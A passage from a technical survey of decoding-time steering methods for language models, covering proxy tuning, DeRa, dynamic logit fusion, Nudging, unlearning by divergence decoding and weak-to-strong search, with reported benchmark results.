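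The size-only pairs produced smaller gains partly because some of their models scored almost the same before tuning. Qwen3-4B scored 17.8% on these tests, and Qwen3-8B scored 18.4%. But even when the models in a pair differed more, a smaller share of the difference transferred than with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B scored 8.9 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B, and training on their log-ratio added 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning had improved Qwen3-4B by 26.9 points, and training on that difference added 26.8. The tests measured mathematical reasoning, so these results do not contradict the evidence that larger models know more facts.

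The tuning difference also depended on the model that received it. The pair of Qwen3-4B models from before and after reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26.8 points but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, from the previous generation, by 1.7. When Wu and colleagues replaced the untuned half of the pair with Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.7 points. These results come from training, not steering, but they suggest that the effect of fine-tuning is not an independent component that researchers can combine with any base model.

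## Setting the strength of the correction, for the whole text or token by token

Most of the results so far come from steering with α = 1, which adds the small pair's logit difference without scaling it. Changing α needs no new training, so a developer can try another value just by generating a new set of test responses. Under the reward view, changing α should have roughly the same effect as tuning again with a different penalty for moving away from the reference model.

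### One number for the whole text

That penalty is β in the RLHF objective. Developers usually find a good value by training several models with different penalties and comparing them, which is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to skip most of this retraining with a method they call DeRa. (Tianlin Liu led this work, and Alisa Liu led the work on proxy tuning.)

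The derivation starts from the exact solution of the objective. With penalty β/α in place of β, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{\alpha r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{ref}(y|x)\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]^{\alpha}$$

For the model tuned with penalty β, the factor in square brackets equals $Z(x)\,\pi_\beta(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

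$$\pi_{\beta/\alpha}(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The reward no longer appears. One tuned model and its reference are therefore enough to work out the best model for any other penalty.

The earlier example had three responses with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose someone has tuned a model with β = 1 and now applies the formula with several values of α:

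| α | Equivalent penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The row for α = 0.2 has the same probabilities as the earlier example with β = 5. Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the reference model and the tuned one. Values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned model in the direction that tuning moved it. At α = 5 almost all the probability is on C, which is close to the collapse that happens without a penalty.

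To generate text, DeRa applies the formula one token at a time, with $h$ standing for each model's logits:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[h_{ref} + \alpha\,(h_{tuned} - h_{ref})\right]$$

This is the steering rule with the reference model in place of L. It uses only two models, but both are full-sized, so it takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation.

The token-by-token version is exact at α = 0 and α = 1, but at other values normalising at each token introduces an error. Raising α above 1 also magnifies any mistake in the log-ratio. For example, a junk token whose weight wrongly grows 1,000-fold at α = 1 grows a million-fold at α = 2.

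The same reasoning extends to a small pair. If S⁺ was tuned with penalty β, steering a large model with strength α should resemble tuning the large model with penalty β/α, to the extent that the correction transfers between model sizes.

### Comparing DeRa with retrained models

Researchers can check this prediction by training a model with penalty β/α and comparing it with the mixture. Tianlin Liu and colleagues began with a toy reward that depends only on length. They trained T5-small, an early Google model, to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with a reward of −1 for any other length. As α increased, the mixture earned more reward, and both its rewards and the spread of its summary lengths were similar to those of the retrained models. A larger language model compared the summaries with the reference model's and judged that their quality fell as they fitted the length limits better.

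A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human comparisons. The team tuned a model with β = 0.1 and then tried six values of α from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts in pairs. The mixtures had win rates similar to those of models retrained with the corresponding penalties, even well above α = 1. Some mixtures with α above 1 beat the original tuned model, which means that its penalty had been too strong, and results from the retrained models confirmed this. With DPO, also at β = 0.1, the best α was below 1. The same penalty was therefore too strong for one training method and too weak for the other, which is a good reason to test different strengths after training.

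The agreement above α = 1 is weaker on another measure, which is how often a model gives the summary people preferred in a pair a higher average log-probability per token. The mixtures stayed close to the retrained models at small α and moved away from them as α grew. Two models can get similar verdicts from a judge on their finished summaries even when their underlying probabilities differ, so extrapolation looks more reliable for finding a promising penalty than for reproducing the model that the penalty would give.

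Very large values of α garble the text. A version of PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments for and against cancelling student debt as neutral prose, without adding anything. At α = 0.011 it added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not among the arguments. At α = 2 it kept to the arguments, and at α = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray numbers. At α = 1 the chat model Zephyr 7B warned a user against making a fake credit card, and at α = 10 it ran its words together. These are single examples, but they follow the usual pattern, in which raising α first strengthens the trained behaviour and then garbles the text.

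The most practical result also comes from Zephyr, whose developers tuned it by DPO with β = 0.1. Tianlin Liu and colleagues tried α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The score at α = 0.5 was already close to its peak, so they trained a new model with the matching penalty, β = 0.2. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM, an arithmetic test, the supervised model before DPO solved 36.5% of the problems, the original Zephyr 12.7%, and the new model 30.0%. The new model also kept about 80% of the original's gain on TruthfulQA. The weaker tuning lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly and avoided most of the damage to arithmetic, and finding it took one new training run instead of a series.

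Retraining at the chosen value also removes the need to run two models. The researchers tried averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits, which takes less computation, but this gave worse results.

### The same control inside one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, put the reference and the tuned model into a single network. They insert a copy of the first layer in front of the original layers, with some of its weights set to zero so that at first it passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this new layer with DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, it holds about 2% of the weights. They put it at the front because preference training works much better there. When they trained a single existing layer of that model instead, its win rate on the Arena-Hard test was 24.8% for the first layer and 8.2% for the last.

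To answer a prompt, the network processes the text twice, once with the new layer and once without it. Both versions go through all the frozen layers, and the program then combines the two sets of logits with strength α. This avoids storing two models but takes nearly twice the computation of running one.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's results changed with α. Arena-Hard consists of demanding open-ended requests, and another language model judged the answers. The second MT-Bench score is for the follow-up question in each conversation.

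| α | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM, correct | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% | 61.1% |

At α = 1 the model did about as well on Arena-Hard as one trained with DPO in all its layers (45.5%), and it did better still when α was raised above 1. Llama 3.1 8B gained even more from this extrapolation, rising from 24.4% at α = 1 to 34.3% at α = 2. But no single α was best on every benchmark. Arithmetic was best with no preference tuning, follow-up questions were best at half strength, and truthfulness was still rising at α = 2.

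Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor follow-up answers to the preference data, which contain only single exchanges. A higher α makes the model better at answering one instruction but worse at keeping track of a conversation, so they change α between turns. With α = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score was 7.71, compared with 5.58 when α stayed at 2.

### Truthful answers and informative answers

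Proxy tuning shows the same kind of conflict within a single test. Alisa Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA's written answers, using their Llama 2 chat pair. The share of true answers kept rising with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that some tuning helps a base model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer. Part of the rise in truthfulness may come from caution rather than better knowledge of the facts.

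Both measures changed smoothly with α, so a developer could choose a value to suit the application. A value of 2 might suit a service that must avoid false statements, and a value nearer 0.4 might suit one that people use for quick information. The default of 1 is a compromise, though it was not chosen as one, and it has the advantage of needing no test data.

### Adding two corrections

A developer can also add the differences from two small pairs, each with its own strength. Mitchell and colleagues did this with emulated fine-tuning, using one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so they could change the balance between them at generation time without further training. This follows from the derivation above with two rewards in the exponent. Tianlin Liu and colleagues show in their appendix that a weighted sum of any number of rewards becomes a weighted sum of log-ratios. For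 example, if the helpful pair triples the weight of a token that begins a detailed answer and the harmless pair cuts it to a fifth, then with both strengths at 1 the token's weight falls to 0.6 times its original value. Raising the helpful strength to 2 brings it to 1.8 times the original. The two strengths therefore determine which trained preference has more influence where they conflict.

### Subtracting what a model should not know

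With suitable small models, the logit difference can remove unwanted content from the large model's output. Merchant and Levy tested their unlearning method, Divergence Decoding, by comparing the steered model with a large model trained without the unwanted data.

The main test was TOFU, in which a model has to forget some facts about invented people and remember others. The large model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the small models had 1 billion weights. The benchmark scores forgetting, remaining usefulness, and privacy. The privacy score drops if the forgotten data look more or less like training data than they would for a model never trained on them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

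| α | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Retrained 8B model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The best earlier methods, which change the large model's weights, had combined scores of 0.67 and reduced its usefulness more. At α = 1.5 the steered model was as good as the retrained one and behaved much like it on each measure. At higher values of α it forgot more than the retrained model, which is a fault if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data. Merchant and Levy give the example of testing an investment strategy on the years before the 2008 financial crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that has forgotten too much would give a lower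 figure, and the test results would be misleading.

Their other rule, which blocks the tokens most strongly linked to the unwanted data, had the highest combined score, 0.85. It scored higher than the retrained model only because it suppressed the data more strongly, and its privacy score was lower, 0.81.

The best strength was above the natural value of 1, probably because the 1-billion-weight models had learned a weaker version of the change than the 8-billion-weight model would have. Consistent with this, small models with 3 billion weights worked best at α = 1.2. But the best value also depends on the task. On questions about news articles from another benchmark, MUSE, it was 0.8 for a pair of models with 1.3 billion weights each and 1.0 for a pair with 2.7 billion each. The word-count models, the alternative that took the least compute, needed α = 10.

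Divergence Decoding was only slightly better than the strongest earlier methods on the MUSE questions, and it was less effective at stopping a model from reciting passages word for word. Simple filters can catch exact copies, but the small models help most when a question asks for the same fact in other words. When the researchers asked the TOFU questions many times to check whether forgotten facts would appear in the answers, a model distilled from the steered output did as well as the retrained one. Distillation also matters because steering hides the data without removing them from the large model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

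The method also works on models that generate images one token at a time. In one test, it made such a model forget half of the dog categories it had learned. The share of the model's pictures of those categories that a judge model recognised fell from 97% to 20% at α = 1 and to 1% at α = 5. For the other half, the share stayed at about 96%. The pictures of forgotten categories also looked worse. At α = 5, a second judge preferred them to the original model's pictures only 31% of the time.

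A difference between two models can weaken safety training as well as strengthen it.

### Choosing a strength for every token

One number for the whole text treats a token that starts an explanation and a token inside a date alike, although the small pair probably has something useful to add at only one of them. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, introduced dynamic logit fusion, which picks a new α at every position. They assume that tuning should move the large model as far as it moved the small one, where distance means KL divergence. Since the divergence depends on the order of the two models, they use both orders and choose the α that minimises

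$$\left[D(P \,\|\, L) - D(S^+ \,\|\, S^-)\right]^2 + \left[D(L \,\|\, P) - D(S^- \,\|\, S^+)\right]^2$$

where P is the steered distribution and the letters L, S⁺ and S⁻ stand for the models' next-token probabilities. The program tries up to 20 values, usually between 0 and 2, and keeps the best. This requires no further passes through the models, so the method took 166 seconds for 1,000 test items, compared with 158 for a fixed α and 60 for the tuned 13B model alone.

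Under this assumption, the rule may apply the strongest correction where the large model needs it least, because it matches the size of the small model's change and not the resulting probabilities. Suppose S⁻ gives two tokens 50% each and S⁺ gives them 90% and 10%, so that the divergences between them are 0.37 and 0.51, depending on direction. If the large model also gives the tokens 50% each, the rule chooses α = 1 and the steered model matches S⁺. If the large model already gives the first token 90%, even α = 2, the largest value allowed, moves it less than the small model moved, so the rule chooses that value and raises the token to 99.9%. Supervised tuning towards a target of 90% would have left this model unchanged. The large model's first choice stays the same here, but sampled text becomes less varied.

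The method nevertheless improved the scores. Fan and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with pairs of small tuned and untuned models, in two sizes, on five tests covering arithmetic, misleading questions, trivia, news summaries and general knowledge. The table gives the average scores.

| Small pair | 13B untuned | Small tuned alone | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, dynamic α | 13B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
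| 1.1B | 29.9 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 47.8 |
| 7B | 29.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 |

The dynamic strength also beat fixed values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the plotted tasks, and the best fixed value differed between tasks. The paper reports that the method closes 96.4% of the gap to full fine-tuning with the 7B pair and 72.9% with the 1.1B pair. Those figures are the steered score divided by the tuned score, so they include what the untuned model could already do. When the gap is measured from the untuned model's score, the method closed 90% of it with the 7B pair and 28% with the 1.1B pair, compared with 81% and 10% for α = 1.

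Steering with the 1.1B pair hurt the untuned 13B model on two tests, although the averages don't show it. With α = 1, its score fell from 46.1% to 31.5% on TruthfulQA and from 51.3% to 39.9% on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. With the dynamic strength, the scores fell only to 37.1% and 48.3%, but the large model still did better on both tests without steering. The small untuned model scored 25.0% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four options, so the difference between it and its tuned version can't have contained much knowledge worth transferring. A weak pair is safest where the large model fails because it lacks a format or a habit, as on the trivia questions, where steering with the same pair raised the score from 36.4% to 53.8%.

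Fan and colleagues also gave the program four small specialists to choose from at each token, for arithmetic, misleading questions, trivia and summaries, with poor results. With 7B specialists, the steered 13B model averaged 27.5% on the four tasks, while a single 7B model trained on a mixture of all four kinds of data averaged 34.0% by itself. On trivia, the steered model scored 22.5%, far below the untuned 13B model's 36.5%, even though one of its specialists had been trained for it. On MMLU, which none of the specialists had been trained for, it matched the untuned model's 51.3%. It is evidently hard to pick the right specialist by how much it differs from S⁻, because a specialist in the wrong subject can differ just as much as one in the right subject.

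The large model can also outweigh a small tuned model that is right. Suppose the large model has seen very little of some language and gives the correct next word a probability of 1% and a wrong one 60%. Tuning a small model on that language has raised its probability for the correct word from 20% to 80% and lowered its probability for the wrong one from 10% to 5%. With α = 1, the weights are 0.04 for the correct word and 0.30 for the wrong one, so the combination is usually wrong even though the small tuned model alone would usually be right. With α = 2, the weights are about equal. Raising α helps here only because the small pair is better than the large model at every relevant word, and whoever sets α would have to know this in advance.

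One solution is to let the weight of the large model change as well. *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning* (Azim, Rahman and Mohammed, 2026) does this for models that write captions for pictures. A small network predicts from each picture how much weight to give each of the three models, which adds 0.03 seconds. The weights vary between pictures but not between the tokens of a caption. On medical scans and everyday photographs, the steered models did as well as fully fine-tuned ones and mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. However, the network has to learn good weights from examples, which the method by Fan and colleagues does not require.

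### Correcting only some of the tokens

If tuning changes only a small share of a model's choices, a program could leave the large model alone most of the time. Nudging, which Fei and colleagues compared with proxy tuning, works this way. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. The small tuned model then supplies the next word, and the large model continues from there. The method relies on the observation that base models tend to be unsure at the positions where tuning would have changed their choice. With small models about a tenth of the large model's size, Nudging performed nearly as well as the large tuned models and sometimes better.

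Nudging does not add logits, so it needs only the small tuned model and not its untuned version. Either the large model or the small one chooses each token alone. In the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the large base model gave 1955 a probability of 60%, Paris 30% and Boston 5%, while the small tuned model gave Boston the highest probability. With a threshold of 50%, the large model writes 1955, which does not answer the question. With a threshold of 70%, the small model takes over and writes Boston. The steering rule, which combines the predictions of the large and small models, chose Paris. In practice, the small model would more likely have taken over earlier and written the opening of a sentence, such as "He was born in", after which the large model would have been well placed to write Paris on its own. Nudging therefore works best when the small model's words concern the form of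 the answer and the large model supplies the facts. It is least reliable when the large model is uncertain about a fact.

The threshold sets the strength of the correction, as α does in steering. With a low threshold, almost all of the text comes from the base model, and with a high one, almost all of it comes from the small model. Steering with a large α isn't limited to this range. It can extrapolate beyond what either small model would write, which is also why it can make the text less fluent.

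## Searching with the small pair as judge: weak-to-strong search

Weak-to-strong search, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the large model's next-token probabilities unchanged, unlike proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning (EFT) and their relatives. The large model writes several candidate stretches of text by ordinary sampling, and the search scores each one by its log-ratio under the small pair. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, has the large model continue them, and repeats until the response is complete.

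In this role, the small pair only chooses among passages that the large model wrote, so a junk token with an enormous ratio appears only if the large model samples it. The program also doesn't need the large model's token scores, and the models can have different vocabularies because the small pair can re-encode the text in its own tokens. However, the large model has to write a lot of text that the program throws away.

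### What the log-ratio of half a response measures

The implicit reward ranks finished responses to the same prompt, but search has to rank unfinished ones, and a promising start can still lead to a bad answer. The log-ratio of an unfinished response reflects how it might end.

Let *y′* be the beginning of a response. The tuned model's probability of writing *y′* is the total probability of all the complete responses that start with it. If the tuned model is the optimal one from the RLHF objective, this total is

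$$\pi^*(y'|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y \text{ starting with } y'} \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi_{ref}(y'|x)$ turns the sum into an average over the ways in which the reference model would finish the response. Define the value of the unfinished response as

$$V(x,y') = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x,y')}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

Before anything has been written, this is $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms then gives

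$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y'|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y'|x)} = V(x,y') - V(x)$$

The running log-ratio is therefore, up to the scale β, the value of the current state minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every response, so ranking drafts by log-ratio ranks them by value. The value of a complete response is its reward. Zhou and colleagues reach the same result from an equation that Rafailov and colleagues derived for single tokens, in which each token's log-ratio is the change in value that the token causes. When these changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel.

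In the earlier example with β = 1, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose B and C begin with the same word. The reference model writes that word 50% of the time and the tuned model 82% of the time, so the word's log-ratio is about 0.5. After that word, the reference model would finish with B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, which gives a value of 1.52. Subtracting the prompt's value of 1.03 also gives about 0.5.

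The plain average reward after that word would be 1.4, and the best possible reward is 2. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the value always lies between these two. It moves towards the best possible reward as β shrinks and towards the plain average as β grows.

They also prove that the equation holds for any two language models if the reward is the pair's own implicit reward. But that reward matches what people want only to the extent that tuning succeeded. Gao and colleagues' objection that training leaves the scores of partial responses poorly determined is consistent with this. The value of a partial response depends on the log-ratios of all its possible endings, and training compares only a handful of them.

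Another limitation is that the value averages over endings the small untuned model would write, but in a search the large model writes the ending. The opening of a proof that only the large model could complete may therefore get a low value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the searched model may not achieve this value, and treat it as an approximation of how good a draft is in the long run.

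The weak-to-strong search paper provides some direct evidence that the scores of short stretches of text are useful. Its preliminary experiment trained two larger models by reinforcement learning, with a GPT-2 pair's log-ratio as the reward. Giving the reward every few tokens, rather than only at the end of the response, made training faster and the final scores higher.

### Chunk-level beam search

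The search has three settings. The beam width *W* is the number of drafts the program keeps, *K* is the number of continuations it samples for each draft, and *L* is the length of a continuation, or chunk, in tokens. (This *L* is a number, not the large model.) The procedure is:

1. Start with *W* copies of the prompt, each with an empty response.
2. For each draft, sample *K* chunks of *L* tokens from the large model. A draft that has already ended stays as it is.
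3. Compute the small pair's log-ratio for each of the *WK* extended drafts, counting the whole response so far and not just the new chunk.
4. Keep the *W* drafts with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every remaining draft is complete, then return the one with the highest log-ratio.

Suppose *W* = *K* = 2 and someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. With invented numbers and short chunks, the search could go like this:

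| Round | Continues | New chunk | Its log-ratio | Running total | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | "Blot it with a cloth, then" | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | Prompt | "Sorry to hear that! First," | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 1 | Prompt | "Shirts come in many" | −0.4 | −0.4 | No |
| 1 | Prompt | "Red wine is made from" | −0.9 | −0.9 | No |
| 2 | "Blot it…" | "rinse it in cold water." | 1.9 | 3.0 | Yes |
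| 2 | "Blot it…" | "put it in the dryer." | −0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | "Sorry…" | "check the shirt's label." | 0.3 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 2 | "Sorry…" | "buy a new shirt." | −1.4 | 0.2 | No |

Both remaining drafts are complete, and the program returns the advice to blot and rinse. If it had kept only one draft after the first round, it would have kept the apology, and its best total would have been 1.9.

With *W* = 1, *K* = *N* and chunks of unlimited length, the procedure becomes best-of-*N* sampling: the large model writes *N* complete responses and the small pair picks one. This can raise the probability of any response at most *N*-fold, because the response has only *N* chances to appear. With shorter chunks and *W* = 1, the same kind of limit applies to each chunk, so four candidates per chunk over ten chunks could raise a response's probability by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Short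 chunks therefore steer much more strongly than best-of-*N*, while each chunk is still one the large model was reasonably likely to write.

At the other extreme, when chunks are one token long and every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, the procedure becomes ordinary token-level beam search on the log-ratio. The large model then has no influence, because it only proposes candidates. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, studied the greedy form of this search with a tuned model and its own untuned version. Without a restriction on candidate tokens, the search typically produced degenerate text, so they applied the filter from contrastive decoding to the tuned model's probabilities.

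With that filter, human raters preferred the method's answers to the tuned model's ordinary greedy output in 58.7% of comparisons. But the method depended on having the right untuned model. On one preference dataset, its answers scored 19.27 on a reward model, compared with 13.64 for ordinary greedy output. Subtracting a smaller instruction-tuned model from the same family instead lowered the score to 13.08 or 10.88, depending on the model. Results were also mixed for models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. Using naive beam search on top of the method often made the answers worse.

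### GPT-2 as the judge

Zhou and colleagues first tested the search on two tasks where a program could stand in for human judges. One was continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scored by a sentiment classifier, and the other was summarising Reddit posts, scored by a reward model trained on human comparisons. They used these scorers to label the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. To make the untuned model, they ran supervised fine-tuning on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using both the preferred and the rejected responses. They then trained that model with DPO to make the tuned one.

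This pair steered four larger base models (GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). The search used *W* = *K* = 4 and *L* = 5 for all of them. Best-of-*N* also used 16 candidates, and EFT used the best of five strengths. EFT could run only on the two GPT-2 models, which share the small pair's vocabulary.

On summarisation, weak-to-strong search beat the other steering methods by a wide margin and did nearly as well as tuning the large models directly. Even without steering, most of the large models summarised better than the tuned GPT-2 that guided them.

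Where EFT was available, it did better than the search on sentiment, at a strength of 4 by the paper's formula. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that small changes to single words, such as "love" in place of "hate", make a review positive, and EFT makes that kind of change. A good summary depends on choosing and ordering whole phrases, which suits the search because it compares passages. This is plausible, but the researchers also gave EFT an advantage by picking its best strength while leaving the search's settings fixed.

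In one example, the prompt was "While I don't consider myself". GPT-2 Large alone continued with a remark about feeling old, which scored 1.96. EFT scored 4.85 and best-of-16 scored 5.03. The search scored 5.19 with a continuation whose writer is not "a huge fan of the series" but enjoys watching it regularly. The directly tuned model scored 5.40.

The best settings also differed between the tasks. With 16 candidates per round, sentiment scores were highest when the program kept one draft and sampled 16 continuations. Summaries were best with eight drafts and two continuations each, probably because keeping several drafts stops the search from committing early to a poor one. Shorter chunks helped on sentiment, while a medium length worked best for summaries. A few words are enough to tell whether a review is friendly, but they reveal little about whether a summary will cover the main point.

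### Do weak models make a strong one stronger?

The main experiment used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the win rates are corrected for its preference for longer answers. The judges were two existing 7B pairs, Zephyr 7B Beta and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, each paired with its version from before DPO. On their own, the tuned models won 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons, respectively.

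| Large model | Alone | EFT, Zephyr pair | Best-of-*N*, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Best-of-*N*, Tulu pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | – | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | – | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
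| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | – | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

The search raised every large model's win rate with either pair, by about 3.5 points on average. Searching alone does not explain the gain, because win rates barely moved when Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary beam search on the large models' own probabilities. Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, went from 34.4% to 34.9%.

However, much of the gain came from simple selection. Best-of-*N* achieved about 70% of the search's average improvement with the Zephyr pair and about a third with the Tulu pair. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with the Zephyr pair, the search used chunks of 100 tokens because OpenAI's interface had to process the whole text again for every chunk. It beat best-of-*N* by only half a point there, or about four of the 805 requests. A difference this small could be chance, although the search beat best-of-*N*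 in all ten comparisons.

These results support only a narrow form of the claim that weak models can make a strong one stronger. The large models were already instruction-tuned, so the small pairs added the effect of a little more preference tuning. The search also adds no knowledge, since it only selects among answers the large model could already write. Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce the small models' training, so they did not tune the large models directly, and it is unknown how much of the gain from direct tuning the search achieves.

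Another weakness is that the win rates measure only GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, since no people judged the answers. The researchers also scored the answers with two separate reward models, which mostly agreed with GPT-4 Turbo. But for Llama 2 70B Chat with the Tulu pair, both reward models ranked EFT above the search.

Still, the Tulu pair clearly chose well among the answers of a model that wins a third of its comparisons, even though tuning had raised the small model's own win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%. The pair produced the best result in the table. Recognising a good answer seems to be easier than writing one, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles. The result is also some of the best evidence that a small pair can give sensible scores to text from a larger model.

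Zhou and colleagues left open whether this works when questions have right answers. Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, using a judge trained for the purpose. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that its log-ratio with the untuned version predicted whether solutions to 33,000 mathematics problems were correct. The judge picked one of 64 attempts by each of three models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On average it picked correct answers more often than six public reward models and two methods that label individual steps automatically.

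This model was a good judge but did not become better at solving problems itself. The only variant whose own answers improved was the worst judge. Leaving out the untuned model reduced accuracy little or not at all, so a strong tuned model's probabilities may be informative enough on their own, at least for ranking finished mathematics solutions.

The main practical objection to search is the amount of computation it takes. With *W* = *K* = 2, a 70B model generates about four tokens for each one kept, and a 7B pair must score them all, which brings the total to almost five times the computation of a normal answer. EFT with the same models adds about 20%. With *W* = *K* = 4 and three 7B models, search takes roughly 48 times the computation of a single answer from the large model.

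### When more search makes answers worse

Every learned reward contains errors, and picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to select one whose score is too high. If 16 answers are equally good but the judge's scores vary at random, the winner will be whichever answer the judge overrates most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

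They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-*N* answers can change direction at most once as *N* grows. It may keep rising, or it may rise and then fall while the judge's score keeps rising. To test this, they trained small reward models with 44 million weights on labels from a better reward model, with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong. In some runs, quality, as measured by the better model, rose and then fell as *N* increased.

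Their remedy is to choose among the candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. A temperature controls how much to trust the judge. Choosing the temperature requires some true quality scores, for example from a more expensive reward model. In a simulation where the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen temperature raised true quality by about 10% over plain best-of-*N* once there were around 50 candidates.

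Rafailov and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models when they searched over a tuned model's own probabilities, which they prove is equivalent to searching for reward with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. They used the Pythia model they had tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Searching with five beams raised its win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, but with more beams the summaries became far longer and the win rate dropped, even though the evaluator, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers.

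Chunk-level search could have a similar problem with length. A finished draft's total is fixed, while unfinished drafts can keep adding positive log-ratios, so the search may favor longer drafts. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length, which suggests that the gains reported there were not just due to longer answers.

This limit also appears outside text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to steer larger image and video generators. As the correction grew stronger, every quality measure rose to a broad peak and then fell. At the peak, the steered generator matched or beat the small tuned model on most measures.

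### Later methods

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) drop the search and return to correcting each token, but train the small model differently. They run an untuned model on human preference data twice, once with an instruction to be helpful and once with an instruction to be lazy. Only the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two runs get a reward, which is positive in responses that people preferred and negative in those they rejected. They then train a 7B "doctor" model on these rewards, with an objective designed to preserve variety in its answers. To generate text, they multiply the large model's probability for each token by the doctor's probability raised to the power 0.8, without dividing by an untuned model's probability.

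The doctor steered versions of Tulu 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, the steered models beat versions tuned directly with DPO at all three sizes. At 70B, the steered model's win rate was 82.5% and the DPO model's was 82.0%, a difference of about four requests. These win rates are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' results because they were measured against the 7B supervised model, which is much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. Matching a directly tuned 70B model with a 7B guide is still a strong result, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment on instruction following did not include a directly tuned model for comparison.

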